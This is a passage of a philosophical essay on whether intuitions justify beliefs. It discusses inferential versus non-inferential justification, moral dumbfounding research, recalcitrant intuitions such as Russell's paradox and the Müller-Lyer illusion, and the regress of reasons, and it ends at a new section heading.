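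Much of the evidence that intuitive judgments are non-inferential shows only that people make them without conscious reasoning, or that audiences accept them without argument. As the wet street example shows, neither fact settles how a judgment is justified. Chalmers himself thinks it far from obvious that the intuitions philosophers appeal to have non-inferential justification, and Cappelen thinks most of them don't. In Cappelen's view, people can't see everything that justifies such a judgment, and they mistake the hidden part for non-inferential justification.

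The answer also depends on what an intuition is. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* describes inference roughly as a movement of the mind that carries justification from one justified state to another. If an intuition is a seeming, it can't be justified or unjustified, so a belief based on it counts as non-inferential. If an intuition is the judgment itself, we still need to know what the judgment is based on. But defenders of seemings can't use this definition of inference to settle whether intuitive judgments are justified without inference, because background beliefs might have produced the seeming, as Jill's belief made Jack's face look angry to her.

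### What people know about "Feynman"

According to one theory of names that Kripke attacked, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Kripke imagined a man in the street who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman. When asked who Feynman is, the man can say only that he's a physicist or something, which doesn't distinguish Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time. Kripke thought that the man still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman, and if that's right, the theory is false.

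Cappelen attributes our agreement with Kripke to what we already know. People have a lot of tacit knowledge, which they can't immediately bring to mind. You know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, though you have probably never thought about it. You also know what thousands of people are called, and you have spent years using names and hearing others use them. Cappelen thinks this knowledge justifies the verdict about Feynman before a reader has put any argument into words.

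Readers can usually recover parts of the argument when asked why they agree. They may say that the man is like many other people who successfully use a name to talk about somebody, or that if he got his facts wrong, we would blame him for being wrong about Feynman, which suggests that he means Feynman. People soon get lost when they try to fill in the details, but Cappelen points out that the same happens with explicit arguments from analogy.

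If the verdict rests on reasons like these, a critic might attack them by pointing out differences between this man and ordinary users of names, or by arguing that whom we blame is a poor guide to what words refer to. A defender would then have to answer these objections, and couldn't just repeat that the verdict seems true.

Cappelen calls what people can work out in this way "Socratic knowledge", a term taken from Weatherson. On Weatherson's definition, a person has Socratic knowledge of something if they would come to know it when asked to consider it in the right way, and if the asking isn't itself their evidence. Someone who hears a Gettier case for the first time and says "of course" already had Socratic knowledge that such a case refutes the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. If someone learns from the story that some philosophers' examples make sense only to people who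 know which cars come from which countries, they did not have Socratic knowledge of that, because the story was their evidence.

Weatherson thinks that much of this knowledge consists of skills. Children learn to pick out the cause of an event from everything else that happened before it, using rules of thumb that would be false if stated as general laws. He retells a case from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which the commander of a team of firefighters in a burning kitchen heard himself shout at them to get out, without knowing why. The floor collapsed almost as soon as they had left. The commander realised only afterwards that the fire had been unusually quiet and his ears unusually hot.

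Cappelen and Weatherson agree that past experience shapes our verdicts, but Weatherson still calls intuitions non-inferential. The commander's years of experience had trained him to respond to quiet, hot fires. He didn't need a belief about what such fires mean, and he couldn't have stated one at the time. Cappelen thinks a verdict such as the one about Feynman usually has an inferential justification that we can't fully see.

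The Feynman case does not clearly favor either account, because both predict that the verdict will come more easily than the reasons for it. The arguments that readers recover fit Cappelen's account slightly better, but people can also invent reasons afterwards for something they did out of trained habit.

Cappelen adds that people who think hard about Kripke's cases reason slowly and attend to their grounds, so their conclusions aren't intuitive in the psychologists' sense. This may be true, but slow thinking isn't always inference. One of Audi's examples of a self-evident proposition is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Most people have to reflect before this seems true. On Audi's view, reflection helps them understand the proposition, and their understanding then justifies the belief without acting as a premise. Similarly, someone may need to look at two white paint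 samples for a minute before seeing, without inference, that one is slightly yellower.

Audi is right that a judgment reached by long reflection can be non-inferential, but his example is less convincing. Most people accept the claim about grandmothers once they think of a woman carrying her daughter's embryo, and the claim that a woman can do this looks very much like a premise. Whether someone inferred a judgment depends on whether reflection gave them a better grasp of the proposition or a further fact to reason from, not on how long they reflected.

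### Inference that nobody notices

Balcerak Jackson (2018), in *Intuitions as Inferential Judgments*, rejects the orthodox view that intuitions are like perception and give non-inferential justification. She argues that the intuitions philosophers use in thought experiments are judgments that result from inference, and that if they are justified at all, they are justified inferentially. Psychology supports her claim about where these judgments come from much more directly than her claim about what justifies them.

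Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, largely follows the account of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think that people make many inferences spontaneously and without controlling them. Such inferences change what a person believes "without the individual's attending to what justifies this modification". Nagel's example is reading faces. Adults are very good at telling fear from surprise by tiny differences in brow position and nostril shape. They usually notice the fear but not these differences, and many would find it hard to describe them.

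Nagel thinks we normally recognise knowledge in a similar way. "Know" and "think" are the eighth and twelfth most common verbs in the Oxford English Corpus, and judgments that people make so often tend to become automatic. Following Gettier's story may take effort, but the judgment about it can still be effortless, just as we recognise a friend's face without effort after searching for it in a crowd.

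Nagel also describes Alvin Goldman's proposal about the hidden process. Goldman suggests that we compare the way someone came to believe something with a stored list of good ways, such as sight, hearing and logical reasoning, and bad ways, such as guesswork and wishful thinking. BonJour had imagined a person who trusts his own psychic powers, which happen to be reliable, and readers may feel that this person's beliefs are unjustified. Goldman explains this by saying that we have already listed trust in psychic powers as bad, because it produces false beliefs in the real world, and that we don't immediately change the list when a story says the powers work. If he is right, the verdict depends on background knowledge that doesn't apply to the story, and a reader who realised this would have a reason to distrust the verdict.

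But an unconscious process can produce a judgment without making its justification inferential. Psychologists call a process inference when it gets from information to a conclusion, and in that sense even seeing an apple may involve inference, since the brain works out the apple's shape from the light reaching the eyes. Yet we can be justified in believing that there is an apple on the table without having justified beliefs about light, and that a friend is frightened without having justified beliefs about nostrils. To show that the verdict on Smith has inferential justification, Balcerak Jackson also has to show that it rests on something the reader believes, and that the reader's justification depends on that belief.

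### Bertrand, Peggy and Zinar

Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, argues that some judgments don't fit comfortably on either side of the usual division, and that the verdict on Smith is one of them. She describes three people:

- Bertrand reads a description of a Gettier case that doesn't mention whether Smith knows, and judges that Smith has a justified true belief without knowledge.
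- Peggy's field assistant describes a bird in flight, and Peggy, who can't see it, judges that it is a goat-eating nutcracker.
- Zinar is cooking when Elif says in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, that she is hungry. He takes her to be asking for an invitation to dinner.

None of the people making these judgments reasons consciously, and none can say much about how they reached the judgment or what justifies it. Malmgren assumes that such judgments are sometimes justified and asks how that is possible.

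She first gives a reason to call intuitive judgments inferential. Bertrand is justified in believing that Smith lacks knowledge only if he is justified in believing that Smith fits the description. But he could lose his justification for the verdict and still be justified in believing that Smith fits the description. Similarly, the woman at the window could be wrong about the rain and right about the street, but her justification for her belief about the rain depended on her belief about the street.

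Malmgren argues that what Bertrand believes about Smith's situation helps explain why he reaches his verdict. Someone might object that his belief about the description merely makes the verdict possible, just as oxygen makes it possible to write a philosophy paper without explaining why anyone writes one. Malmgren also doubts that theories of non-inferential justification can cover all three cases. Peggy isn't looking at the bird, so perception can't directly justify her judgment. Philosophers who appeal to intellectual seemings usually say that these justify a priori beliefs, and a belief about a passing bird isn't a priori.

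The claim that the judgments are inferential is no easier to defend. On the standard view, a person's belief is justified by inference only if a good argument supports it and the person was already justified in believing every premise. "Smith fits the description" is one premise, but it doesn't by itself support "Smith doesn't know", and it is hard to say what other premise Bertrand relies on.

Malmgren looks for the rest of the argument by asking what Bertrand's judgment commits him to. Someone who judges today that it rained because the street is wet would be irrational not to judge the same if they saw a wet street tomorrow in circumstances that were alike in every relevant way. Similarly, Bertrand is committed to judging a woman in Smith's position as he judges Smith, but not someone who also had an independent way of knowing who would get the job. By comparing enough variations, we arrive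 at something like the principle that people have justified true belief without knowledge if they reach a true belief competently but by accident, have no undefeated reason to doubt it, and have no other way of knowing it.

This principle would complete the argument, but Bertrand probably doesn't believe it. He may not even have the concept of an undefeated defeater. He also can't have learned the principle by generalising from all his verdicts on Gettier cases, because then the verdicts would justify the principle and we would still need to know what justified them.

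Perhaps the person judging the case follows the principle as a rule and doesn't believe it as a premise. Malmgren replies that to apply the rule he would still have to judge that Smith reached his belief competently but by accident, and he may never have considered that either. We could say that he needs no premise except the description of the case. But then we would have to explain why his verdict is better justified than that of someone who jumps to it from the same description without anything like the principle to guide them.

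Malmgren's solution is that something like the principle may exist in Bertrand's mind in a form he can't inspect, and may help to cause his judgment. She calls such information "collaterally available" and argues that it can help to justify the judgment without itself being justified. A belief has to be justified before it can justify anything else because people can call to mind, examine and revise their beliefs. They can't do this with information they can't access, so it makes no sense to demand that the information be justified.

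Malmgren thinks that hidden information can contribute to justification only if it interacts with the person's beliefs, so that it tends to improve when people correct their beliefs. She contrasts it with the information used in the early stages of vision, which stays the same whatever the person comes to believe. She thinks the interacting kind can contribute because it extends our own efforts to get things right. She leaves open whether to call the result a new kind of inferential justification or something that is neither inferential nor non-inferential.

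This account explains why Bertrand doesn't notice any inference even though his verdict depends on something like a principle. But it requires that the information behind our verdicts interacts with our beliefs. Weatherson suspects that our rules of thumb operate in parts of the mind that ignore much of what we believe, and he thinks this makes intuitions a useful independent check on theories.

There is some evidence for both pictures. Gettier's readers reached a verdict that contradicted a theory many of them accepted, as Weatherson would predict. Yet Weatherson also reports that for about a decade he hasn't come across anything that even sounds like a counterexample to his favourite theory of "if" sentences. He thinks the theory has trained his intuitions, so he asks his colleagues for theirs. Perhaps our beliefs affect the hidden information, but only over years. In that case, a philosopher's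 verdicts would be a better check on a theory they had just met than on one they had long defended.

### Whether moral intuitions need confirmation

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that informed people have any non-inferentially justified moral beliefs, but his argument doesn't depend on finding hidden premises behind those beliefs. He argues that people who know how often moral judgments go wrong need some further reason to trust any particular one. Bedke, in *Moral Intuition*, lists five grounds for his suspicion:

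- Moral views affect our own interests, so we are likely to be biased.
- People disagree about morality, often without any reason to think that one side is more likely to be right.
- Emotions influence moral views and cloud our judgment.
- The circumstances often encourage illusions, as when the wording of a case affects people's responses to it.
- Moral beliefs may come from suspect sources, such as the influence of the rich and powerful.

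The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Informed people have reason to think that any given moral intuition may well be mistaken.
2. They are therefore justified in relying on it only if they have some reason to think that it isn't one of the mistaken ones.
3. If a belief is justified only with the help of such a reason, its justification is inferential.
4. Therefore, informed people have no non-inferentially justified moral beliefs.

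Sinnott-Armstrong allows that moral beliefs can be justified. On his view, a reader of Thomson's case who checks for these influences may be justified in believing that the surgeon must not operate, but the justification is then inferential.

Some critics doubt that moral intuitions are as unreliable as the first step implies, but the main reply is to the third step. Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, treat Sinnott-Armstrong's grounds for suspicion as defeaters, and point out that answering a defeater can restore a belief's original justification. They use a standard example in which you see a widget in a factory that looks red, and someone tells you that red lights are shining on it. Then you discover that the lighting is normal. You are again justified in believing that the widget is red, and your justification is still that it looks red.

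The fact that the lighting is normal tells you nothing about the colour of the widget, and you couldn't infer the colour from it. In the same way, a reader may discover that they have no personal stake in the case of the surgeon and that they aren't upset. This may remove a reason for distrusting their verdict, but they couldn't infer from it that the surgeon must not operate. The belief depends on the defeater's having an answer, but it doesn't rest on the answer as a premise. (If the reader's answer is an independent argument that the surgeon must not operate, then it does supply premises, but Sinnott-Armstrong needs to show that no other kind of answer will do.)

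Schwind (2019) argues in *Do Psychological Defeaters Undermine Foundationalism in Moral Epistemology?* that this reply fails because it treats all defeaters alike. Some defeaters are weak, because they are implausible or come from someone we have no reason to trust, while others are robust. Schwind argues that only the answer to a robust defeater is part of the belief's justification, and that Sinnott-Armstrong's defeaters may be robust.

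Schwind argues in defence that intuitionists in ethics can count such answers as part of the justification, as long as the answers don't entail moral claims, and "I have nothing to gain from this" doesn't. If that is right, some moral beliefs can still be justified without resting on other *moral* beliefs, which may be all that intuitionists need. But they would have to give up the stronger claim that these beliefs don't rest on any other beliefs.

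The concession looks unnecessary. You need a better answer if the factory owner tells you about the red lights than if a passing stranger does. Even then, learning that the lights are off gives you no evidence about the widget's colour. A defeater's credibility affects how badly we need an answer to it, but doesn't turn that answer into evidence for the original belief.

Schwind also discusses William Alston's distinction between *being* justified in a belief and *justifying* it, which means giving reasons for it. Someone challenged by Sinnott-Armstrong may have to give reasons, but it doesn't follow that their belief rested on those reasons all along. The distinction doesn't answer Sinnott-Armstrong's argument by itself, because people who know about the sources of error have the same defeater even when no one challenges them. Answering the argument also requires Ballantyne and Thurow's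 reply.

Bedke doubts that it matters much whether the step from an intuition to a belief is an inference. He says we can ask whether the step produces justified beliefs without settling that first, and he wants to know why the difference is important. It is important in the Feynman case, because a verdict that rests on hidden premises can be no more secure than they are, and a critic can look for a false one. It matters less for Sinnott-Armstrong's challenge, because his critics can be right about inference and still have to take his practical advice. A reader who stands to gain from one verdict on a case has to allow for that before trusting the verdict, whether or not doing so counts as an inference.

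## Whether intuitions hold out against evidence

Philosophers call intuitive judgments recalcitrant in two senses. In the first, a claim still seems true to someone who has excellent evidence that it is false. In the second, which is Cappelen's, someone keeps a judgment even after the arguments given for it fail.

The difference matters because someone whose argument for a claim fails only has less reason to believe it, whereas someone who finds evidence against the claim has a reason to reject it. Boghossian thinks Cappelen's sense adds nothing to the idea that a judgment doesn't depend on argument. If a woman's belief never depended on an argument, we would expect her to keep it when the argument fails.

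Boghossian also thinks that even the keenest defender of intuitions shouldn't expect an intuitive *judgment* to survive every argument against it. If no plausible theory of the world could accommodate a claim, that would override any justification the intuition had given for it. Sensible people would then stop making the judgment, but the claim might still seem true to them.

### A refuted principle that still seems true

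The usual example is about sets. A set is a collection that we treat as a single thing, such as the set of Jane Austen's novels. It seems obvious that every condition picks out a set, namely the set of exactly the things that meet the condition. In symbols, where ∈ means "is a member of" and φ is any condition, the principle says that there is a set y such that, for every x:

x ∈ y ↔ φ(x)

In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a condition that cannot pick out a set. Most sets are not members of themselves. For example, the set of Austen's novels is not one of Austen's novels. So let the condition be "is not a member of itself", and call the set that it picks out R. Then:

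1. For every x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.
2. This is true of everything, so it is true of R: R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.

If R is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. So no such set exists, and the principle is false. The proof assumes nothing else about sets, so no new discovery about sets could rescue the principle. Mathematicians now use a weaker principle, on which any set has a subset containing exactly those of its members that meet the condition.

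Many people who follow this proof find that the original principle still seems true. Boghossian describes a similar experience with numbers. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair each whole number with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on) with none left over. Boghossian accepts this, yet it still seems to him that there are more whole numbers, and he has to recall the considerations against this to stop himself from believing it.

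Philosophers often compare such cases with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads that point outwards. It still looks longer to people who have measured both lines many times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the comparison shows how independent intuitions are of what a person explicitly believes. Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions may be similar illusions, which remain appealing even when we have a theory that shows they are mistaken.

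### Are these intuitions beliefs?

If an intuition can survive its own refutation, it seems that intuitions can't be beliefs. A mathematician who has understood Russell's proof doesn't believe that every condition picks out a set, but she may still have the intuition that it does. Nor do people have to solve a paradox first. Someone might suspend judgment about every claim in a paradox while each still seemed true. (On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe gives the example of a person with three steady intuitions about free will that cannot all be correct.)

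A philosopher who thinks intuitions are beliefs can reply that the mathematician has contradictory beliefs, as people sometimes do. David Lewis, who held that intuitions are opinions, wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

But Lewis's beliefs could coexist because he didn't bring them together, whereas the mathematician can consider the principle and its refutation at the same time and still feel the principle's appeal. She wouldn't rely on the principle in a proof, bet on it or tell a student that it was true. If she still believes it, her belief has almost none of the usual effects of a belief.

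Bengson uses a similar case against the view that intuitions are *inclinations* to believe. He imagines a professor who accepts a strong form of physicalism, on which the physical facts settle all the facts about consciousness. Her theory implies that zombies, creatures physically identical to us but with no conscious experience, are impossible. When she thinks about zombies, it still strikes her that they could exist. But she is so confident in physicalism, and so distrustful of her intuitions about what is possible, that she no longer feels even tempted to believe it.

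Dr Jones, by contrast, is still drawn to a theory that no longer strikes him as true. If both cases are possible, a person can have either a felt inclination or an intuition without the other.

Those who hold that intuitions are inclinations to believe can reply that the professor is still inclined to believe that zombies are possible, but that a stronger inclination to accept physicalism hides this. Bengson answers that the hidden inclination would not be conscious, whereas the professor's intuition is. This won't persuade Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, who deny that intuitions are always conscious.

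Some people also find it odd to say, "It strikes me that zombies are possible, but I don't feel any inclination to believe it." Bengson thinks the oddness may come from the conventions of conversation. People who say that something strikes them as true usually give the impression that they are inclined to believe it, although their words don't imply this.

The Müller-Lyer illusion supports Bengson here. People who have known about it for years still see the lines as unequal but rarely feel tempted to believe that they are. Boghossian's experience with numbers gives less support, since he still has to resist the intuitive judgment. Recalcitrance is therefore strong evidence that intuitions are not ordinary beliefs, but much weaker evidence that they are not inclinations to believe.

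### Judgments that outlive their arguments

Psychologists have studied recalcitrance in Cappelen's sense under the name "moral dumbfounding". Björklund, Haidt and Murphy first reported it in *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), where they define it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

The researchers interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia about stories designed to be shocking but harmless. In the best-known one, an adult brother and sister sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. When a student said this was wrong, the interviewer argued back. For instance, if a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point out the contraception.

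The share of students who said that what the pair did was all right rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. The rest still condemned it, and many eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Jonathan Haidt concluded that people condemn the act because of a flash of revulsion and look for reasons afterwards. In his lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Stephen Butterfill mentions a second study, in which giving people a distracting task made them more dumbfounded without changing their judgments. This suggests that finding reasons takes mental effort that making the judgment doesn't.

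But the students may have had good reasons that they stopped mentioning. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's happy ending was, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

They then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their mind. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. But none of the 21 could believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer asked 17 of them about this inconsistency, and all 17 admitted that they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most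 said that they felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts aren't wrong. Fourteen students qualified. Four of them had said the act was not all right, and after an interview only one still personally disapproved of it, in conflict with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues report this as a rate of 1 in 53, just under 2 per cent.

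That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the study can show, because most of the 53 were never in a position to be dumbfounded. One case among the few who were is very weak evidence about the rate. The interviews are better evidence, and they show that people can stop defending a reason while still accepting it. If so, their judgment hasn't persisted without reasons.

Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have expected harm *because* they thought the act was wrong. Their reasons would then be sincere, but their judgment wouldn't be based on them.

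Later studies found dumbfounding more often, though not at Haidt's rate. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews with four stories. People admitted to having no reason 17 per cent of the time, and said only something like "it's just wrong" 9 per cent of the time. When people did the task on a computer, 20 per cent of a student sample and 16 per cent of an online sample admitted to having no reason.

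*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the method outside the West. After three counterarguments, people chose between saying that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a reason. Of 42 students in China, 21 chose the second answer for at least one of four stories, as did 89 of 181 people in India. People's average ratings of how wrong the acts were did not change significantly.

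Of all the stories, the philosophers' case of pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley most often left the Indian participants without a reason. Forty-seven of the 181 thought pushing the person was wrong but couldn't think of a reason, while 93 said they could give one.

These figures may be too high, because people who said they had a reason had to type it on the next page, which gave anyone in a hurry a motive to say they had none. Butterfill likewise suspects that people rushed through the earlier computer studies. McHugh and colleagues, however, argue that the criteria Royzman used to exclude people were wrong about half the time, and that some dumbfounding remains under criteria with an error rate below 10 per cent.

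It is reasonable to conclude that some people keep a moral judgment after running out of arguments for it, but that many who seem to do so have unstated reasons. Neither group is evidence that such judgments have a special status. People may lack an argument because their judgment comes from skill, understanding or prejudice, and in all three cases they would keep the judgment after losing an argument it never depended on.

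### Whether reflection changes verdicts

Unlike the students in Haidt's study, who had someone arguing with them, people might or might not change their verdicts on philosophers' cases when they simply think harder. Some philosophers dismiss surveys about these cases because they think the answers are hasty. Ludwig, for example, holds that judging a case correctly can take considerable reflection.

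Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this in five experiments with just over 1,800 people. Some participants answered in the ordinary way. Researchers encouraged the others to reflect in one of four ways:

- making them wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering
- promising them double pay for the right answer (everyone in this group got the money)
- telling them that they would have to explain their answer in detail
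- giving them a mathematical puzzle first

One case was a version of the stopped clock, in which a woman at a station happens to read the correct time. In another, Kate has studied hard for a history exam, goes blank, and writes down the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death without much conviction. More than 80 per cent of the ordinary group said Kate knew the year, but only about 30 per cent said she believed it. Most philosophers think this combination is impossible, because they hold that knowing something requires believing it.

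Encouraging reflection made almost no difference. In the first experiment with the clock, money and the need to give reasons seemed to bring people slightly closer to the philosophers' verdict that the woman doesn't know the time. When Kneer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 264 people, those who expected more money were more likely to say that she knows, though the researchers suspect this reversal may be due to chance. People who took longer to answer, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, gave much the same answers as everyone else.

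Kneer and colleagues suggest that when people reflect, they mostly look for reasons for a verdict they have already reached. In other experiments, reflection does correct people's answers to reasoning problems, but Kneer and colleagues think this happens because those answers are wrong by the person's own standards. Their explanation fits Thompson's finding that people were more likely to revise an inference that had not felt right.

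The experiments don't show that reflection is useless, since waiting a minute is very different from discussing a case in a seminar. Kneer and colleagues also say that they tested only reflection in the ordinary sense of careful, attentive thought, not the judgments from pure conceptual competence that Ludwig has in mind. Nobody gave the participants any evidence against their verdicts, so the experiments don't show whether they would have kept those verdicts in the face of it.

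The results do count against treating stability as a sign of truth. Most participants thought the woman at the station knew the time, and they still thought so after reflection. Most philosophers think she didn't, and many have reflected on such cases for years. Both verdicts are stable, and at least one is false.

### Intuitions that change

Other intuitions do give way. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant has to choose one of three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats. The contestant chooses the first door. The host, who knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it, opens the third. Should the contestant switch to the second?

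In the Monty Hall problem, switching doors after the host reveals a goat doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. Most people have the intuition that switching makes no difference, since two doors are left and the car could be behind either. The contestant's first choice is right one time in three, and then switching loses. The other two times, the host has to open the only other door with a goat, so the car is behind the remaining door and switching wins.

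Some people accept this proof while it still seems to them that the odds are even. It often helps to imagine a hundred doors. The contestant chooses one, and the host opens 98 others, all with goats behind them. It now seems obvious that the car is probably behind the other closed door. This also changes some people's intuition about the version with three doors, so they no longer need the proof to resist the old one.

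An argument can therefore change an intuition as well as a belief, but it seems to do so by getting people to see the case differently. Learning that an intuition is false may not change it. Similarly, measuring the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't change how they look, but psychologists have found that the illusion shrinks when people judge the lines repeatedly. Practice can change intuitions too, if Berghofer is right that we learn to have them much as people learn to see tiny breaks in a line.

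Weatherson suspects that his favourite theory of "if" sentences has trained his intuitions, which suggests that intuitions can be trained unintentionally. This is a reason to be cautious about intuitions that change. The hundred doors help people see something true, but a philosopher who spends years with a false theory may come to find it intuitive in much the same way. How well an intuition holds out against evidence is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of pressure it is under.

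### A check on theory or a stuck needle

Defenders of intuition can treat recalcitrance as an advantage. If our intuitions always conformed to our theories, they could never count against a theory. A fuel gauge would be useless if it always showed what the driver expected. Readers' responses to Gettier's cases show that people can have an intuition that contradicts a theory they accept.

An intuition's persistence against contrary beliefs gives us a reason to think that it isn't just a product of somebody's theory, but no reason to think that it responds to the facts. A fuel gauge with a jammed needle also ignores what the driver expects, but it doesn't respond to the fuel.

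We can sometimes test whether an intuition responds to a relevant difference. In the standard Monty Hall problem, the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, so switching doors gives better odds than staying. Suppose instead that the host doesn't know, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. The odds are then even. The usual intuition is that they are even in both games, so it doesn't respond to whether the host knows or is guessing. We can show this by calculating the odds, or by playing each game a thousand times and counting the results.

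The intuition that Smith lacks knowledge does respond to some changes in the case. If he had also seen a letter offering him the job and had counted the coins in his own pocket, he would seem to us to know that the successful candidate had ten coins. But to find out whether the intuition responds to the right changes, we would need to know what knowledge depends on, and intuitions about cases are one of our main ways of finding that out.

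The same difficulty faces anyone who calls a moral intuition an illusion, as Kagan suggests some may be. We know that the Müller-Lyer lines create an illusion because we can measure them, and logic alone refutes the principle about sets. A utilitarian who says that our intuition about Thomson's surgeon is an illusion can test it only against a theory. The theory can discredit the intuition only if we have better reason to believe the theory than to believe that the surgeon must not operate.

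One stubborn illusion doesn't discredit a whole source of evidence. We trust our eyes despite the Müller-Lyer illusion, because we can correct our beliefs about the lines even though they still look unequal. Similarly, it isn't irrational if the principle about sets keeps seeming true to someone who has followed Russell's proof, but it would be irrational for them to go on believing it. Whether Bengson's professor is right to disregard her intuition that zombies are possible therefore depends on how good her reasons for physicalism are. Even if she has had that intuition every day for ten years, she has little more evidence than she had on the first day, because false intuitions can last just as long.

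## Whether intuitions can justify without support of their own

If someone asks Bengson's professor why it should count for anything that zombies seem possible, she may have nothing to add except that they do seem possible. Defenders of intuition think this can be enough, and the main reason to hope they are right comes from a problem about beliefs of every kind.

### The regress of reasons

A man believes he has missed his train because he read in the timetable that it left at twenty past three. He trusts the timetable because it has been right before, and he believes it has been right because he remembers catching trains by it. Someone can then ask why he trusts his memory. His reasons may go on forever, return to one he has already given, or stop at one for which he has no further reason. Few philosophers think anyone has an endless supply of reasons, a belief offered as a reason for itself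 is poorly supported, and a belief with no reason behind it looks like a guess.

Foundationalists say that chains of reasons end, and that they can do so because some beliefs are justified without depending on other beliefs. They often place intuitions at the end of these chains. On the modest version that Bengson defends, the judgment that Smith does not know, in Gettier's example, is justified by its seeming so, and the seeming itself needs no justification.

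Descartes wanted his foundations to be certain, but a justification can be foundational, meaning that it depends on nothing else, without being strong enough for certainty. Someone who glimpses a fox at dusk may have only a weak reason to think it was a fox, even though he doesn't infer this from anything else. A mathematician, on the other hand, may be nearly certain of a theorem that depends on a hundred earlier steps. So the falsity of the heap principle shows that foundations can be mistaken, but not that intuitions can't be foundations.

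Coherentists think it is a mistake to picture reasons as a line. In a crossword, each answer supports the answers that cross it, and none of them comes first. On this view, the verdict on Smith is justified if it fits with the rest of what we believe, and intuitions have no standing of their own. The trouble is that a good novel is also coherent. If a verdict counts for nothing until it fits, we can make our beliefs coherent by throwing out every verdict that is awkward for our theory. (A crossword has clues as well as crossing words.)

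John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium in response to the worry that our moral judgments are full of accidents and distortions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he kept only considered judgments, which people make in circumstances suitable for moral deliberation, and then looked for principles that accommodate them. Norman Daniels added relevant background theories as a third element and called the result wide reflective equilibrium. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a judgment is justified if it coheres with the rest of our beliefs after we have revised them all where necessary.

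Reflective equilibrium may give intuitions a large role or hardly any. It is a way of correcting foundations if considered judgments deserve some trust at the start, and a form of coherentism if they don't. Rettig, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, asks whether the method involves ethical intuitions at all. A judgment that somebody has weighed for a week need not be an intuition.

In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich argues that reflective equilibrium can't tell us which of several ways of thinking to adopt. A gambler who feels that red is due after ten blacks could adopt the principle that luck evens out, find that it fits his other judgments about roulette, and so be in equilibrium. If we think he is still unjustified, we must think his starting points were bad, which means that starting points can be better or worse before anyone fits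 them together. Only a strict coherentist can avoid asking how good our own starting points are.

### Sellars's dilemma

Wilfrid Sellars argued that no experience could stop the regress. His argument takes the form of a dilemma:

1. An experience either has a content, meaning that it represents things as being a certain way, or it doesn't.
2. If it has no content, it can't be a reason to believe one thing rather than another.
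3. If it has a content, it needs justification itself.
4. Therefore, no experience can justify a belief without needing justification.

A throb or a flash of light may have no content, in which case it is hard to see what it could support. Intuitions have content, such as that Smith does not know, so those who think intuitions can justify beliefs without support of their own have to reject the claim that anything with content needs justification.

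Bengson denies that intuitions need justification of their own, because he takes them to be presentations, and nobody forms a presentation on grounds that could be good or bad. He can also point to other states with contents that plainly need no justification, such as imagining a beach ball floating on the sea. But imagining a ball gives nobody a reason to believe there is one, so a follower of Sellars can reply that a state supports a belief only if it puts something forward as true, and that any state that does so has to be justified.

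The Müller-Lyer lines suggest that the follower of Sellars is wrong to think experiences need justification. The lines still look unequal to a woman who has measured them, so her experience presents as true something she has excellent reason to reject. If experiences needed justification, hers would be unjustified, and she would be at fault for the way the lines look. But she is at fault only if she *believes* that they are unequal. Jill, whose unfounded belief makes Jack's face look angry to her, is a harder case, and some readers will feel that her experience is irrational. Even so, Bengson has the stronger general argument, though it exempts only the seeming from the need for justification, not the judgment based on it.

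A state that needs no justification may still depend on something else to justify a belief. Bengson describes two views, liberal and conservative. Liberals say that an impression of an apple justifies belief in the apple as long as the person has no reason to question the impression. Conservatives say that the person must also have prior warrant for another claim, such as that her impressions are usually accurate. Bengson develops the liberal view but thinks conservatives could accept much of what he says, since they can treat the prior warrant as a condition that lets the impression justify the belief. Crispin Wright, a conservative about perception, thinks we have some of these warrants by default, without earning them by collecting evidence. Robert Cummins thinks that intuition has to earn its warrant and that it cannot do so.

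### Checking the telescope

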